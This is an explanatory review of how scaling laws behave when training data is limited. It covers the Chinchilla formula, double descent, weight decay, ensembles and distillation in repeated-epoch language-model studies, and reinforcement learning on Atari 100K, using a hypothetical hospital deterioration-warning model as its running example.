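# Scaling laws and scarce data: when larger models may not generalise better in safety-critical settings

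## What scaling laws say and when data become the limit

A neural scaling law is a formula that predicts how well a neural network will perform from its size, the amount of training data and the computing power used to train it. Researchers fit the formula to many small training runs and then use it to plan a large one. The best-known examples come from language models, whose performance improves smoothly as size, data and computing power grow together, but in many other uses of machine learning the amount of data cannot grow.

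A hypothetical hospital wants a model to warn staff when a patient is about to deteriorate. It has the records of 50,000 past patients and cannot get more. Its engineers could train a model ten times larger than the present one. About one patient in a thousand has an unusual reaction that the records barely cover, and a missed warning for them may be fatal. Would the larger model miss fewer of these patients, or more?

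The hospital is in a data-limited regime, meaning that model performance is limited mainly by the supply of distinct data rather than by model size or compute. It is also a safety-critical setting, where a single failure can cause death, injury or comparable harm. Scaling laws help with the hospital's question, but less than people often assume.

### The formula, term by term

A network's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and its loss is a score for how bad its predictions are. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and its loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. The loss on examples kept out of training (held-out data) is the one that matters, because it measures how well the network performs on new cases (generalisation).

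Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They fitted this formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain however large the model and dataset were, because text is partly unpredictable. The size term, A/N^α, is the loss added by having too small a model, and it shrinks as N grows, at a rate set by α. The data term, B/D^β, is the loss added by having too little training data, and it shrinks in the same way as D grows. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

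Now fix the data at 200 million tokens and let only the model grow.

| Parameters | Size term | Data term | Predicted loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 300 million | 0.53 | 1.95 | 4.17 |
| 3 billion | 0.24 | 1.95 | 3.88 |
| 30 billion | 0.11 | 1.95 | 3.75 |
| No limit | 0 | 1.95 | 3.64 |

The first tenfold increase in parameters lowers the loss by 0.29, which reduces the model's uncertainty from the equivalent of choosing among 65 equally likely tokens to choosing among 48. The next tenfold increase lowers the loss by only 0.13, and all further growth can lower it by no more than 0.11 in total. Adding parameters does not change the data term. Doubling the data to 400 million tokens would lower the loss by 0.34, more than the first tenfold increase in parameters.

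These constants are slightly wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the original data points from the colours in a published figure and refitted the formula. They traced the errors to rounding in the published exponents and a fitting procedure that stopped too early. Their constants give a size term that falls from 0.54 to 0.24 and a data term of 1.92, so the example barely changes.

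A bigger worry is that the example lies far outside the data used to fit the formula. The smallest training set in the original experiments was 25 times larger than the example's 200 million tokens. A 3-billion-parameter model would also have only 0.07 training tokens per parameter, a range where the formula is known to fit poorly. Besiroglu and colleagues left five runs with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter out of their main fit because some had losses up to 70% higher than other models with similar compute, which they could not explain. For extrapolation to larger runs, *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula's predictions got worse as the gap in compute between the fitted and predicted runs widened. The table is therefore best read as an illustration of how the formula behaves, not as a set of reliable predictions.

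### Why the formula never predicts harm

Increasing N always lowers A/N^α and leaves the other terms unchanged. The formula therefore never predicts that a larger model will have higher loss, though it may predict an improvement too small to justify the cost.

This follows from how Hoffmann and colleagues set up their experiments. They fitted the formula to loss on the training text, which was legitimate because their models had more text than they could use and typically passed over it once. Each new batch was therefore as unfamiliar to the model as held-out text, and the model had almost no opportunity to memorise its training data at the expense of everything else. The hospital's model would have plenty of opportunity to do so, because it would go over the same 50,000 records again and again. For text that a language model trains on repeatedly, *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained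 Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) adds a further term that can make the predicted loss rise.

Hoffmann and colleagues' 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, beat the earlier 280-billion-parameter Gopher for about the same compute because it trained on more data, 1.4 trillion tokens compared with 300 billion. By the formula, Chinchilla's smaller size raises its loss by about 0.03 relative to Gopher's, while its extra data lowers it by about 0.09. With the same amount of data for both, the formula predicts a lower loss for Gopher, so Chinchilla's win is not evidence for smaller models.

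The other result is the rule of thumb of about 20 training tokens per parameter. It is a guide to dividing a fixed compute budget between a larger model and more data when more data is available. It doesn't imply that someone with only 200 million tokens should use at most 10 million parameters. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the ratio is optimal only for minimising training loss at a fixed training budget. The figure also varies with the text corpus and fitting method. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) reports that changing both moved the best size for Gopher's budget from 40 billion parameters to 73 billion.

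### Overfitting, and the peak that sometimes goes away

For a larger model to do harm there has to be some further mechanism, and the classic candidate is overfitting: improvement on the training data that leaves performance on unseen data worse. The textbook explanation runs through bias and variance. Imagine collecting many training sets of the same size from the same source and training a fresh copy of the model on each. Bias is how far the average of the copies' predictions lies from the truth. Variance is how much the predictions scatter around that average. For squared error,

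expected error = bias² + variance + irreducible noise.

A model with little capacity can represent only a narrow range of functions, none of them close to the truth, so it has high bias. A model with a lot of capacity can get close, but it can also fit the quirks of its particular training set, so it has high variance. Test error plotted against capacity is therefore U-shaped, with the best model at the bottom. On this account, the hospital should choose the model at the bottom of the U rather than a larger one.

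Large neural networks did not seem to follow the U-shaped curve, because many of them fit their training data perfectly and still predict well. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, proposed that the U is only the left half of a longer curve. They measured capacity by parameter count. In one experiment, they trained a two-layer network, with its first layer frozen at random values, on 10,000 images of handwritten digits. Test error fell, then rose as the number of adjustable features approached 10,000, the point at which the model could just fit every training image. The model was useless as a classifier at that point, but with more features the error fell again, eventually below the lowest point of the original U. They called this pattern double descent. The point where training error reaches zero is called the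 interpolation threshold.

The error comes down again past the threshold because a larger model has many parameter settings that fit all the data, and the training method can find a smooth one. At the threshold, roughly one setting fits, and it may produce a contorted curve. Belkin and colleagues illustrate this with ten data points. A curve built from 40 random features passes through all ten, but it has large coefficients and swings sharply. A curve built from 4,000 features also passes through all ten and is visibly smoother, and the overall size of its coefficients, on a comparable scale, is less than a quarter as large.

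Double descent is older than deep learning. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) traces it back to some three decades before Belkin and colleagues' work and shows it in a linear model. In *Deep Double Descent* (2019), Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues also found it in modern image classifiers and translation models, where bigger models did worse around the peak. The effect was strongest when they had deliberately corrupted some of the training labels, but it also appeared in several cases without added corruption.

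They also found that the peak's position depends on what they call effective model complexity, not on parameter count alone. This is the largest number of training examples that a given training procedure can fit with almost no error. Longer training raises it, and noisier labels lower it because noise is harder to fit. The peak occurs when this number is close to the number of examples available. More data can therefore hurt, since a larger dataset may move the peak onto a model that was previously past it. In their translation experiments, some models did worse with 18,000 training sentences than with 4,000. So the hospital cannot tell from parameter counts alone whether a model ten times larger would be closer to the peak or past it.

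It may also be possible to remove the peak. Regularisation is any constraint in training that discourages overfitting. The commonest kind is weight decay, which penalises large parameters, and stopping training early is another. Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, proved a strong result for one family of linear models. Each model gets a random projection of the input down to d dimensions, and training minimises

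(sum of squared errors) + λ × (sum of squared coefficients).

When the penalty strength, λ, is tuned for each d to minimise expected test error, that error is never higher at size d + 1 than at size d, for any number of training examples. The proof assumes the inputs are Gaussian with equal spread in every direction, which real data are not. But in an experiment with small image-recognition networks on a standard set of photographs in 100 classes, tuning weight decay separately for each size also largely removed the peak.

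Tuning weight decay separately for each size matters in every experiment that compares a small model with a large one, because no single strength was best for all the networks. A study that keeps weight decay fixed as the model grows changes both the model's size and how far the weight decay is from its best value. If the large model does worse, either could be the reason.

In the proof, the best λ depends on the noise level and the true coefficients. Both are unknown in practice, so practitioners choose λ by checking performance on held-out data. Those data contain very few rare cases, so the choice mostly reflects the common ones. A counterexample in the same paper combines a common, clean input with a noisy one that appears 2% of the time. The noisy input needs heavy regularisation, which spoils the estimate for the clean one. Even with the best available λ, going from one training example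 to two slightly increases the expected error. This is a toy result about adding data, not parameters, but the difficulty of serving common and rare inputs with one penalty also arises outside toy examples.

Double descent is probably less of a concern in practice than its fame suggests. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, point out that it generally does not appear in scaling studies of language models, and they suggest that ordinary regularisation may be the reason. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states that double descent does not mean larger models always generalise better, because the curve depends on the noise, the features, the optimiser and the regularisation.

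### Averaging several models

Another way to reduce variance is to use an ensemble, which combines the outputs of several independently trained models, usually by averaging. In *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, Cheng and Spiegel (2026) trained image classifiers on ten classes with random labels. There was nothing to learn, so the best possible prediction was to give each class a probability of one tenth, for a loss of 2.303. Near the interpolation threshold, individual networks had an average loss of 8.659 because they gave high probabilities to wrong classes, while an ensemble had a loss of 2.303.

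The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of averaging. The ensemble's members were trained with a different method, which adds random noise and penalises large parameters, so part of the improvement came from regularisation. When Cheng and Spiegel averaged ordinary networks with 20% of the labels randomised, they needed at least 32 networks before the error stopped rising between two widths near the peak. The experiment also shows that the choice of measure matters a great deal. With random labels, every classifier is right about a tenth of the time, so the error rate cannot distinguish a model that is uncertain from one that is confident in a wrong answer, a difference that would matter greatly to a doctor reading the hospital's warnings.

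Running dozens of networks at once takes a lot of compute. Distillation trains one model to reproduce the outputs of another model or of an ensemble, which keeps some of the benefit with only one network to run.

### Three tests of generalisation

All the results so far concern new examples from the same source as the training data. For the hospital, these are patients its own wards treated in the same years, whose records it set aside for testing. Scaling laws and the theory of double descent describe performance on this test, which is the easiest one.

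A harder test is to try the model in a new environment, such as a second hospital whose equipment, staff habits and mix of patients are different. A model can do well on held-out patients from the first hospital because it learned patterns specific to that hospital, such as which ward orders which blood test, and then do badly at the second.

The most important test for safety uses rare or shifted conditions, such as a one-in-a-thousand reaction or a new disease that changes what deterioration looks like. A model can become less safe in these conditions even as its average performance improves. Suppose the larger model cuts the error rate on ordinary patients from 5% to 4% but raises it from 10% to 20% in a rare group that makes up one in a thousand patients. The overall error rate still falls from about 5% to about 4%. But if an error on a rare patient does a thousand times as much harm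 as an ordinary error, the expected harm per patient rises by 60%. The hospital would also struggle to notice the problem, because a test set of 5,000 patients would include about five from the rare group, far too few to tell a 10% error rate from a 20% one.

Success on one of these tests is weak evidence of success on the others. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) warns that improving generalisation in some settings could even harm it in others. When a study reports that a larger model "generalises better", it helps to know which test the researchers ran.

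### Learning from one's own actions

Several experiments in later sections use reinforcement learning, where the shortage of data takes a different form. An agent learns by trial and error rather than from a fixed set of examples. *Reinforcement Learning* (Buffet, Pietquin and Weng, 2020) describes this as a loop. At each step, the agent chooses an action based on the state it is in, and the action earns it a reward and determines, sometimes partly by chance, which state comes next. The reward is a number that scores how well the agent is doing, such as points in a game or the distance a robot has walked. The system the agent acts on is called the environment, and the part of the agent that chooses actions is called the policy.

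Immediate rewards can be misleading, since a car that speeds through a junction gains a few seconds but may crash later. Many agents therefore have a second network, the critic or value network, which estimates how much reward the agent can expect to collect after a given state or action. *Taxonomy and Trends in Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control Systems* (2025) describes how the policy acts, the critic evaluates the action, and the policy changes in response. The critic learns by comparing its estimate for the current state with the reward that follows plus its own estimate for the next state. Because part of its training target is its own output, an error in one estimate can carry over into the next, which does not happen to a classifier whose labels come from outside.

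The agent's data also depend on its own behaviour. A robot that falls over in its first second collects thousands of records of falling and none of walking. An agent that settles early on a mediocre route may never try a better one, and further training on its own experience then won't teach it the better route. The mix of situations in the training data also shifts as the policy changes. *Structure in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) lists both exploration and shifting data among the problems specific to the field. These problems make the effect of model size hard to isolate, because two agents of different sizes that start in the same environment soon have different datasets. A gap in their performance may therefore come from differences in what the networks can represent or in the data they were trained on.

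What counts as "more data" is also less obvious for agents. For a long time, researchers mostly trained and tested them in the same environment, which would count as testing on the training set anywhere else in machine learning. Testing for generalisation requires environments the agent has not trained in, and data can then be measured in steps of experience or in the number of distinct environments those steps come from. *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (2022) notes that generalisation gets harder with fewer distinct training environments, even when the test environments come from the same distribution. Ten million steps in ten levels of a game, for example, provide a lot of experience but very little variety. The D in a scaling law for language models does not separate the two measures, so anyone who fits such a law to game-playing agents has to decide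 which one to use.

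## Language models trained repeatedly on a fixed body of text

The effect of model size is easier to isolate in language models than in agents, because a body of text stays the same whichever model trains on it, while an agent's experience depends on its actions. Researchers can give a small and a large model the same text, train both for many epochs (complete passes over the data), and compare their loss on unseen text.

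The result matters to developers because the supply of text appears to be growing much more slowly than their compute. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that web text grows by about 3% a year, while the compute spent on pre-training (the first, general stage of a language model's training) quadruples each year. Over five years, those rates would multiply compute by about 1,000 and text by 1.16. Text is already scarce in many languages. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues) notes that one large web collection, after filtering, holds on the order of 100 million tokens each of Basque, Punjabi and Slovenian.

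### What a repeated token is worth

Muennighoff and colleagues trained more than 400 models, from 10 million to 9 billion parameters, some for as many as 1,500 epochs. At first, repeated data worked almost as well as new data. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than the same model trained once on 178 billion tokens. Beyond four epochs, each further epoch helped less.

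To describe this, they replaced the number of training tokens in the basic scaling law with a smaller number, the effective data:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of epochs after the first, and R* is a fitted constant, about 15, that sets how quickly repeats lose their value. Four epochs over U tokens are worth 3.7U fresh tokens, nearly as much as the 4U that the model processes. Forty epochs are worth 14.9U, and no number of epochs is worth more than 16U. "Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models" treats model size in the same way, so parameters beyond the number suited to the data contribute less and less.

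This formula cannot represent a loss that rises with more epochs or parameters. Adding epochs always increases effective data, and adding parameters always increases effective parameters, though the gains shrink towards zero. The predicted loss falls whenever either quantity increases.

Yet loss did rise in some of Muennighoff and colleagues' own experiments. When they trained models for one epoch on 100 million tokens, those with more than 2 billion parameters did clearly worse than those with 200 million to 1 billion. Some 44-epoch runs got worse midway through training. They left most runs in which loss rose out of the fit, arguing that anyone can stop training early or choose a smaller model. They also guessed that poor training settings caused the rise, and that with the right regularisation extra parameters would leave the loss flat. They tried a well-known method for choosing the learning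 rate (how far each update moves the parameters) for models of different sizes. It raised the loss further, but it doesn't set the strength of regularisation, so their guess remained untested.

Even in these experiments, models improved with a large increase in size before further increases made them worse. For 100 million tokens and a single epoch, the most compute-efficient model has about 7 million parameters. The lowest loss came from models with roughly 20 to 60 times as many parameters, trained for a similar number of epochs.

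### Tuning weight decay for each size

Kim and colleagues tested the guess directly. They fixed the training data at 200 million tokens of web text, ignored compute costs, and trained models with 150 million, 300 million, 600 million and 1.4 billion parameters. They measured loss on 4 million held-out tokens from the same source.

The researchers' standard recipe used a weight decay of 0.1, a value many developers copy from earlier models. They tuned the learning rate and the number of epochs separately for each size. Even so, a nearly tenfold increase in parameters reduced the loss by less than 0.1, and the 1.4-billion-parameter model did slightly worse than the 600-million-parameter one. Overfitting seems to be the main reason, because when they trained all four models for the same four epochs, the larger ones had lower loss on the training text but higher loss on the held-out text.

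Then they tuned weight decay as well. The best values were 0.8 for the smallest model, 1.6 for the next, and 3.2 for the two largest, about 30 times the usual setting. Loss now fell at every step up in size, and followed

L = 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43

where N is the number of parameters in billions. The best model under the standard recipe had a loss of 3.75, so the predicted limit of 3.43 reduces the model's uncertainty from the equivalent of 43 equally likely tokens to 31. The exponent is also much steeper than in the basic scaling law. Each doubling of the model halves the remaining distance to the limit, where the exponent from Hoffmann and colleagues would cut it by about a fifth.

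As in Nakkiran and colleagues' image-recognition experiment, each model size needed its own tuning. When Kim and colleagues found the best weight decay for the smallest model and used it for all the others, the loss no longer fell steadily as the models got larger.

The two largest models differed in shape as well as size, which complicates the comparison between them. Because of presets in the training software, the 1.4-billion-parameter model had 16 layers, each twice as wide as the 24 layers in the 600-million-parameter model. The researchers noticed only after most of the experiments had finished. The odd shape may have contributed to the larger model's worse performance under the standard recipe, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the larger model outperformed the smaller one with the same shape once they had tuned the weight decay.

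The limit of 3.43 is also an extrapolation, from a curve with three constants fitted to four models. Repeating the runs with different random seeds changed the limit by at most 0.02, which suggests that noise has little effect on it. The repeated runs do not show whether the curve keeps its shape for models far larger than 1.4 billion parameters.

### Several small models or one large one

Kim and colleagues also trained ensembles of 300-million-parameter models that differed only in their random starting values and the order of the data. As they added models to the ensemble, the loss approached a limit of 3.34, below the 3.43 they predicted for a single model of unlimited size. An ensemble of three models, with 900 million parameters in total, already had a loss below 3.43.

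Ensemble members worked best with different settings from a lone model. Doubling the number of epochs and halving the weight decay lowered the ensemble's limit to 3.27. One model with these settings had a loss of 3.71 on its own, compared with 3.57 for the best lone model of that size, but eight together reached 3.32. The members overfit in different ways, so much of the error cancels in the average. Training the members independently seems to matter. When the researchers trained ten models jointly, as one system, the result beat a single model by only 0.02.

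This does not make small models better in general. Ensembles of 150-million-parameter models had a worse limit than a single large model, and larger members gave better ensembles. The lowest estimated limit, 3.17, came from letting both the size and the number of members grow indefinitely. The standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to match that. Nobody can train infinitely many infinitely large models, so the result for the best ensemble actually trained is more useful. It had five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, and the standard recipe would need 3.75 times as much text to match it.

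Kim and colleagues used distillation to get most of this gain from a single small model. They had an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models generate text, mixed that text with the original 200 million tokens, and trained a new 300-million-parameter model on the mixture. This distilled model had a loss of 3.36 and kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage over the best lone model of its size. Its loss was also lower than the predicted limit for a single model of any size trained directly on the data. A 300-million-parameter model therefore had enough capacity to reach a loss considerably lower than 3.57, but ordinary training on 200 million tokens didn't find the parameter settings needed.

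Averaging also helped when the researchers trained an existing 3-billion-parameter model further on mathematical text, although stronger weight decay did not. An ensemble of eight models trained repeatedly on 4 billion tokens scored an average of 40.6% on three mathematics tests, compared with 39.2% for one model trained in the ordinary way on 73 billion tokens. Smaller batches and repeated epochs accounted for part of that gain.

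### A penalty for repetition

Lovelace and colleagues set out to write down the cost of overfitting as a formula. They fitted the basic scaling law to models trained for one epoch, then used it to predict the loss of models trained for up to 16 epochs as though every repeated token were new. The actual losses were higher. The gap widened with more epochs, with larger models and with less text, and the simplest formula that captured it has one new constant, P:

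L = E + A/N^α + B/(U × (1 + R))^β + P × R × N/U

The first three terms are the basic law, with repeated tokens counted the same as new ones. The last term is the penalty, which grows with the number of repeats and the number of parameters per distinct token. With one epoch, R is zero, so there is no penalty. Among models trained for more than one epoch, this formula accounted for 95% of the variation in loss, compared with 58% for the effective-data formula.

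When a model with 250 million parameters is trained for eight epochs on 200 million tokens (R = 7), increasing the weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 reduces P by about 70%, from 0.02305 to 0.00707.

| Change | Parameters per distinct token | Penalty, weight decay 0.1 | Penalty, weight decay 1.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.25 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Double the model | 2.5 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| Halve the data | 2.5 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
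| Both | 5 | 0.81 | 0.25 |

Doubling the model and halving the data raise the penalty by the same amount, but they affect the loss differently. Halving the data also raises the data term (by 0.20 at a weight decay of 0.1), while doubling the model lowers the size term, which may or may not offset the higher penalty. With a weight decay of 0.1, the size term falls by 0.12 and the penalty rises by 0.20, so the formula predicts that the larger model's loss will be 0.08 higher. With a weight decay of 1.0, the size term falls by 0.14 and the penalty rises by only 0.06, so the predicted loss is 0.08 lower.

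A version of the formula with four constants fits better than the simplified one-constant version and gives a starting penalty of 0.135 in this example, rather than 0.20. Doubling the model then raises the penalty to 0.34, while halving the data raises it only to 0.24. The increase from doubling the model is about the same as under the one-constant formula, so the larger model still does worse at the lower weight decay.

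Strong weight decay gave higher loss in single-epoch training at every compute budget that Lovelace and colleagues examined, and it helps only when the model repeats its data enough. Raising weight decay further, to 3.0, nearly eliminated the penalty but increased the rest of the loss so much that it was worthwhile only with very little text and a lot of compute.

The value of P also varies between experiments. Switching to more heavily filtered text changed it by only 5%. But when the researchers fitted the same formula to the runs of Muennighoff and colleagues, who had used a different architecture and training setup, P was about an eighth of its value in the researchers' own runs. Anyone applying the formula to a new model would have to measure P again.

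### Larger models for fewer epochs, or smaller ones for more

A developer who runs out of data but still has compute, measured in arithmetic operations, can use it to add parameters or to train for more epochs. Muennighoff and colleagues advised putting more of it into epochs, while Lovelace and colleagues advised putting more into parameters. Lovelace and colleagues tested their advice by calculating the best model under each of three formulas, training those models, and comparing their perplexity on held-out text. Perplexity is the loss expressed as a number of equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

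| Distinct tokens and compute | Basic formula | Effective-data formula | Penalty formula |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 250 million, 5 × 10^18 | 280M parameters, 12 epochs: 25.31 | 500M, 7 epochs: 23.91 | 700M, 5 epochs: 22.90 |
| 500 million, 1 × 10^19 | 390M, 8 epochs: 18.95 | 550M, 6 epochs: 18.65 | 700M, 5 epochs: 18.48 |
| 500 million, 2 × 10^19 | 700M, 10 epochs: 20.44 | 950M, 7 epochs: 19.34 | 2.2B, 3 epochs: 17.73 |

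The largest model performed best each time. Under the basic formula, doubling the compute with 500 million tokens worsened perplexity from 18.95 to 20.44, because the formula specified ten epochs and did not account for overfitting.

The four-constant penalty explains the preference for larger models. Compute is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by tokens processed, so a developer with a fixed compute budget who doubles the parameters must halve the tokens processed, and therefore the number of repeats. Doubling the parameters multiplies the penalty by 2.5, while halving the repeats divides it by 3.2, so the penalty falls by about a fifth. The size term also falls, but the data term rises because the model processes fewer tokens, so the best choice is not simply the largest possible model.

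Lovelace and colleagues attribute the opposite advice to poorly fitting constants. Muennighoff and colleagues took the constants of the basic law from earlier experiments by Hoffmann and colleagues instead of fitting them to their own models. Those constants explained only 71% of the variation among their single-epoch runs, which repeat no data, and refitting raised the figure to 99%. With the original constants, the part of the formula that discounts extra parameters was mostly compensating for the poor fit, which made large models look like a poor choice. After the refit, that discount almost disappeared, and the same formula favoured larger models trained for fewer epochs.

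Muennighoff and colleagues also compared two models directly, using 25 billion distinct tokens and equal compute. They trained one with 6.3 billion parameters for 9.7 epochs and one with 8.7 billion for 7.1 epochs. The smaller model had a slightly lower loss, 2.359 against 2.376. Because the difference is small and the dataset was at least 50 times larger than in the newer tests, the best balance between model size and number of epochs may well depend on scale or on other training choices.

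Weight decay also affects the recommended model size. Lovelace and colleagues increased compute from 3 × 10^18 to 10^19 operations with 250 million tokens of text. At a weight decay of 0.1, the recommended model grew from 350 million to 3 billion parameters, but perplexity fell only slightly, from 23.38 to 23.13. At a weight decay of 1.0, the recommended model grew only to 1 billion parameters, and perplexity fell from 22.93 to 20.34.

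### Hidden words and smaller batches

Two studies from 2026 looked for forms of regularisation beyond weight decay. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained five models with 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters on 100 million tokens. Depth and width grew together, so none of the models had the odd shape of Kim and colleagues' largest model. With strong weight decay tuned for each size, loss fell with each increase in size, from 3.62 for the smallest model to 3.34 for the largest.

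They then added a second training exercise, in which the model also predicts each next token in a copy of the text with a random share of the tokens, up to half, hidden. This makes it harder to succeed by memorising exact passages. The exercise lowered the loss at every model size, by about 0.006 for the smallest model and 0.03 for the two largest, which fits the idea that larger models have more overfitting to correct. Xu and colleagues estimate that it helps about as much as having 1.3 times as much distinct text.

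In the same study, loss after a single epoch mostly rose with model size, from 4.87 for the smallest model to 5.30 for the largest. Overfitting to repeated text does not explain this, because no model had seen any text twice, and neither does the penalty formula. At the study's batch size, one epoch over 100 million tokens allows only about 380 updates, so the larger models may not have had enough training. In that case, the remedy would be more epochs as well as more regularisation.

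Using the regularised models, Xu and colleagues also found that extra text was worth more to a large model than to a small one. The basic law cannot express this, because its size and data terms are separate and the benefit of more text is the same at every size. They proposed a formula that joins the two:

L = E + (A/N^ρ + B/U^(ρ/(1+α)))^(α/ρ)

The scarcer resource dominates the sum inside the brackets, and ρ sets how sharply the bottleneck shifts from one resource to the other. When fitted to models trained on 100 to 300 million tokens, the formula predicted the losses at 400 million tokens with a typical error of 0.006, compared with 0.031 for the basic law. In this formula, too, loss never rises with model size, but that is less of a defect here because the researchers fitted it only to models whose regularisation they had tuned.

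*Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (Min, 2026) examines batch size, the number of text sequences a model processes before each parameter update. Small batches give noisier updates, which probably makes the training text harder to memorise. Min trained models on 1 billion tokens, tuning the learning rate, weight decay and number of epochs for each combination of model and batch size.

| Parameters | Lowest loss, batches of 512 | Lowest loss, batches of 64 |
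| --- | --- | --- |
| 153 million | 3.416 | 3.332 |
| 474 million | 3.136 | 3.093 |
| 1.5 billion | 3.124 | 2.977 |

Tripling the parameters from 474 million to 1.5 billion gained only 0.012 with batches of 512, a common size for models like these, but 0.116 with batches of 64. So tuning weight decay is not always enough for a fair test of model size. With batches of 512, a researcher could have tuned it properly and still found that tripling the model helped little.

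The different kinds of regularisation partly substitute for one another. With batches of 64, the best weight decay was a moderate 0.3 and did not rise as training continued. Smaller batches gave worse results because the extra updates led to more overfitting. Min also found that cutting the documents into new sequences for each epoch helped, as did applying weight decay to the table of numbers that represents individual tokens. These changes, together with using the same table for input and output, lowered the 1.5-billion-parameter model's loss to 2.946 and increased the number of useful epochs from 20 to 32. The 153-million-parameter model had 240 useful epochs, so the larger model still stopped improving much sooner.

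Training with small batches is slow because each update has to wait for the one before. Min estimates that training a model with 70 billion parameters to its best point on 10 trillion tokens would take about 22 years, even with thousands of processors. This estimate extrapolates far beyond models of at most 1.5 billion parameters, and Min offers it only as an illustration. Still, the slowness means that some developers will knowingly settle for weaker regularisation to finish on time, and for them a larger model could still be the worse choice.

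### Whether size did the harm

In these experiments, the harm came mostly from size combined with weak regularisation. The best evidence is that Kim and colleagues reversed the result without changing the models or the text. Their 1.4-billion-parameter model performed worse than a smaller one at the usual weight decay, but better once they tuned the weight decay. Xu and colleagues also found steady improvement with size when they used a better-shaped set of models. The models in these experiments were all small by current standards, mostly under 2 billion parameters.

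Even with the harm removed, making models larger still is not worthwhile. On Kim and colleagues' fitted curve, their largest model is already within about 0.04 of the limit, so a larger one could improve by no more than that. Averaging three models of 300 million parameters would bring a larger improvement. For the hypothetical hospital, this suggests trying stronger regularisation and a small ensemble before a model ten times larger.

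That advice is much less certain to apply in safety-critical settings, because these studies mainly measured average loss on ordinary held-out text from the same source as the training data. A few also ran standard question-answering tests, and the results did not always agree with the loss. In Lovelace and colleagues' experiments, the 2.2-billion-parameter model had the lowest perplexity in the table above, but its average score on 19 other language tasks was slightly worse than that of the 700-million-parameter model trained on the same text with half the compute.

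Averages can also hide large changes in both directions. Xu and colleagues compared two 1.4-billion-parameter models token by token, one trained with the hidden-word exercise and one without. The exercise improved the average loss by about 0.03. It lowered the loss by at least 1 on 6.6% of tokens but raised it by at least 1 on another 5.4%, where the model gave the correct token less than 40% of the probability that the other model did. Some of this variation would appear between any two training runs. The largest gains tended to follow rare names, foreign scripts and garbled web text, which is encouraging for unusual cases, but the average doesn't show which tokens got worse.

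## Atari games learned from 100,000 interactions

When agents collect their own data, researchers can make it scarce by limiting how long each agent plays. The best-known such limit is the Atari 100K benchmark, which gives an agent 100,000 interactions with each of 26 Atari 2600 games. Two results on it seem to conflict. Korkmaz (2026), in *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms*, argues that agents with lower capacity do better when data is scarce. Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2023), in *Bigger, Better, Faster*, got much higher scores by making the network larger. Much of the conflict comes from the word "capacity", which in the first study means the kind of prediction an agent makes and in the second means the width of its network.

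### Two hours of play

An interaction is one choice of action, which the game then repeats for four frames. The 100,000 interactions come to 1.85 hours of play per game, according to *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025). The older standard for Atari agents is 200 million frames per game, which is 500 times as much, or about 39 days of continuous play.

An agent starts from scratch on each game and then plays the same game for its score. The benchmark therefore measures how well an agent learns from little experience, and doesn't test it on levels it has never seen. Since a good score in one game would be a terrible one in another, researchers convert points to a human-normalised score:

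(agent's points − random player's points) / (human's points − random player's points)

A score of 0 matches random play, and 1 matches a professional tester who had about two hours of practice.

The way researchers combine the 26 scores can change which agent wins. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, trained five agents 100 times each on every game and found that estimating the median reliably takes 50 to 100 runs. Most published results came from three or five. A few easy games can dominate the mean, and an agent could score zero on nearly half the games without changing its median. They recommend the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of all runs and averages the rest. It is much less noisy than the median, but it ignores the worst quarter of the results, which matters most in a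 safety-critical setting.

### Why a simpler model can win at first

Korkmaz argues that researchers working on Atari 100K assumed that the best agents at 200 million frames would also be the best at 100,000 interactions, and so compared their new agents with the wrong existing agents. The theoretical part of the argument starts from a bound that Zanette, Lazaric and colleagues proved for a simple kind of agent in *Learning Near Optimal Policies with Low Inherent Bellman Error* (2020). This agent describes each situation and action with d numbers, called features, and estimates future reward as a weighted sum of them, using weights that it learns.

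The bound concerns regret, the total reward that the agent loses over K episodes (complete plays of the game) by not playing perfectly from the start. For episodes of a single step, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the regret of the best algorithm grows as

d√K + √d × I × K

The first term is the reward the agent loses while learning d weights from noisy rewards. The loss per episode is d/√K, which shrinks as the agent gains experience.

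The second term is the loss from using a model that cannot represent the right answer. The agent's training targets depend partly on its own estimates for the next state. Even if those estimates are a weighted sum of the features, the targets may not be. The inherent Bellman error, I, is the largest error that can remain after choosing the best weights. The agent loses √d × I in every episode, however long it plays.

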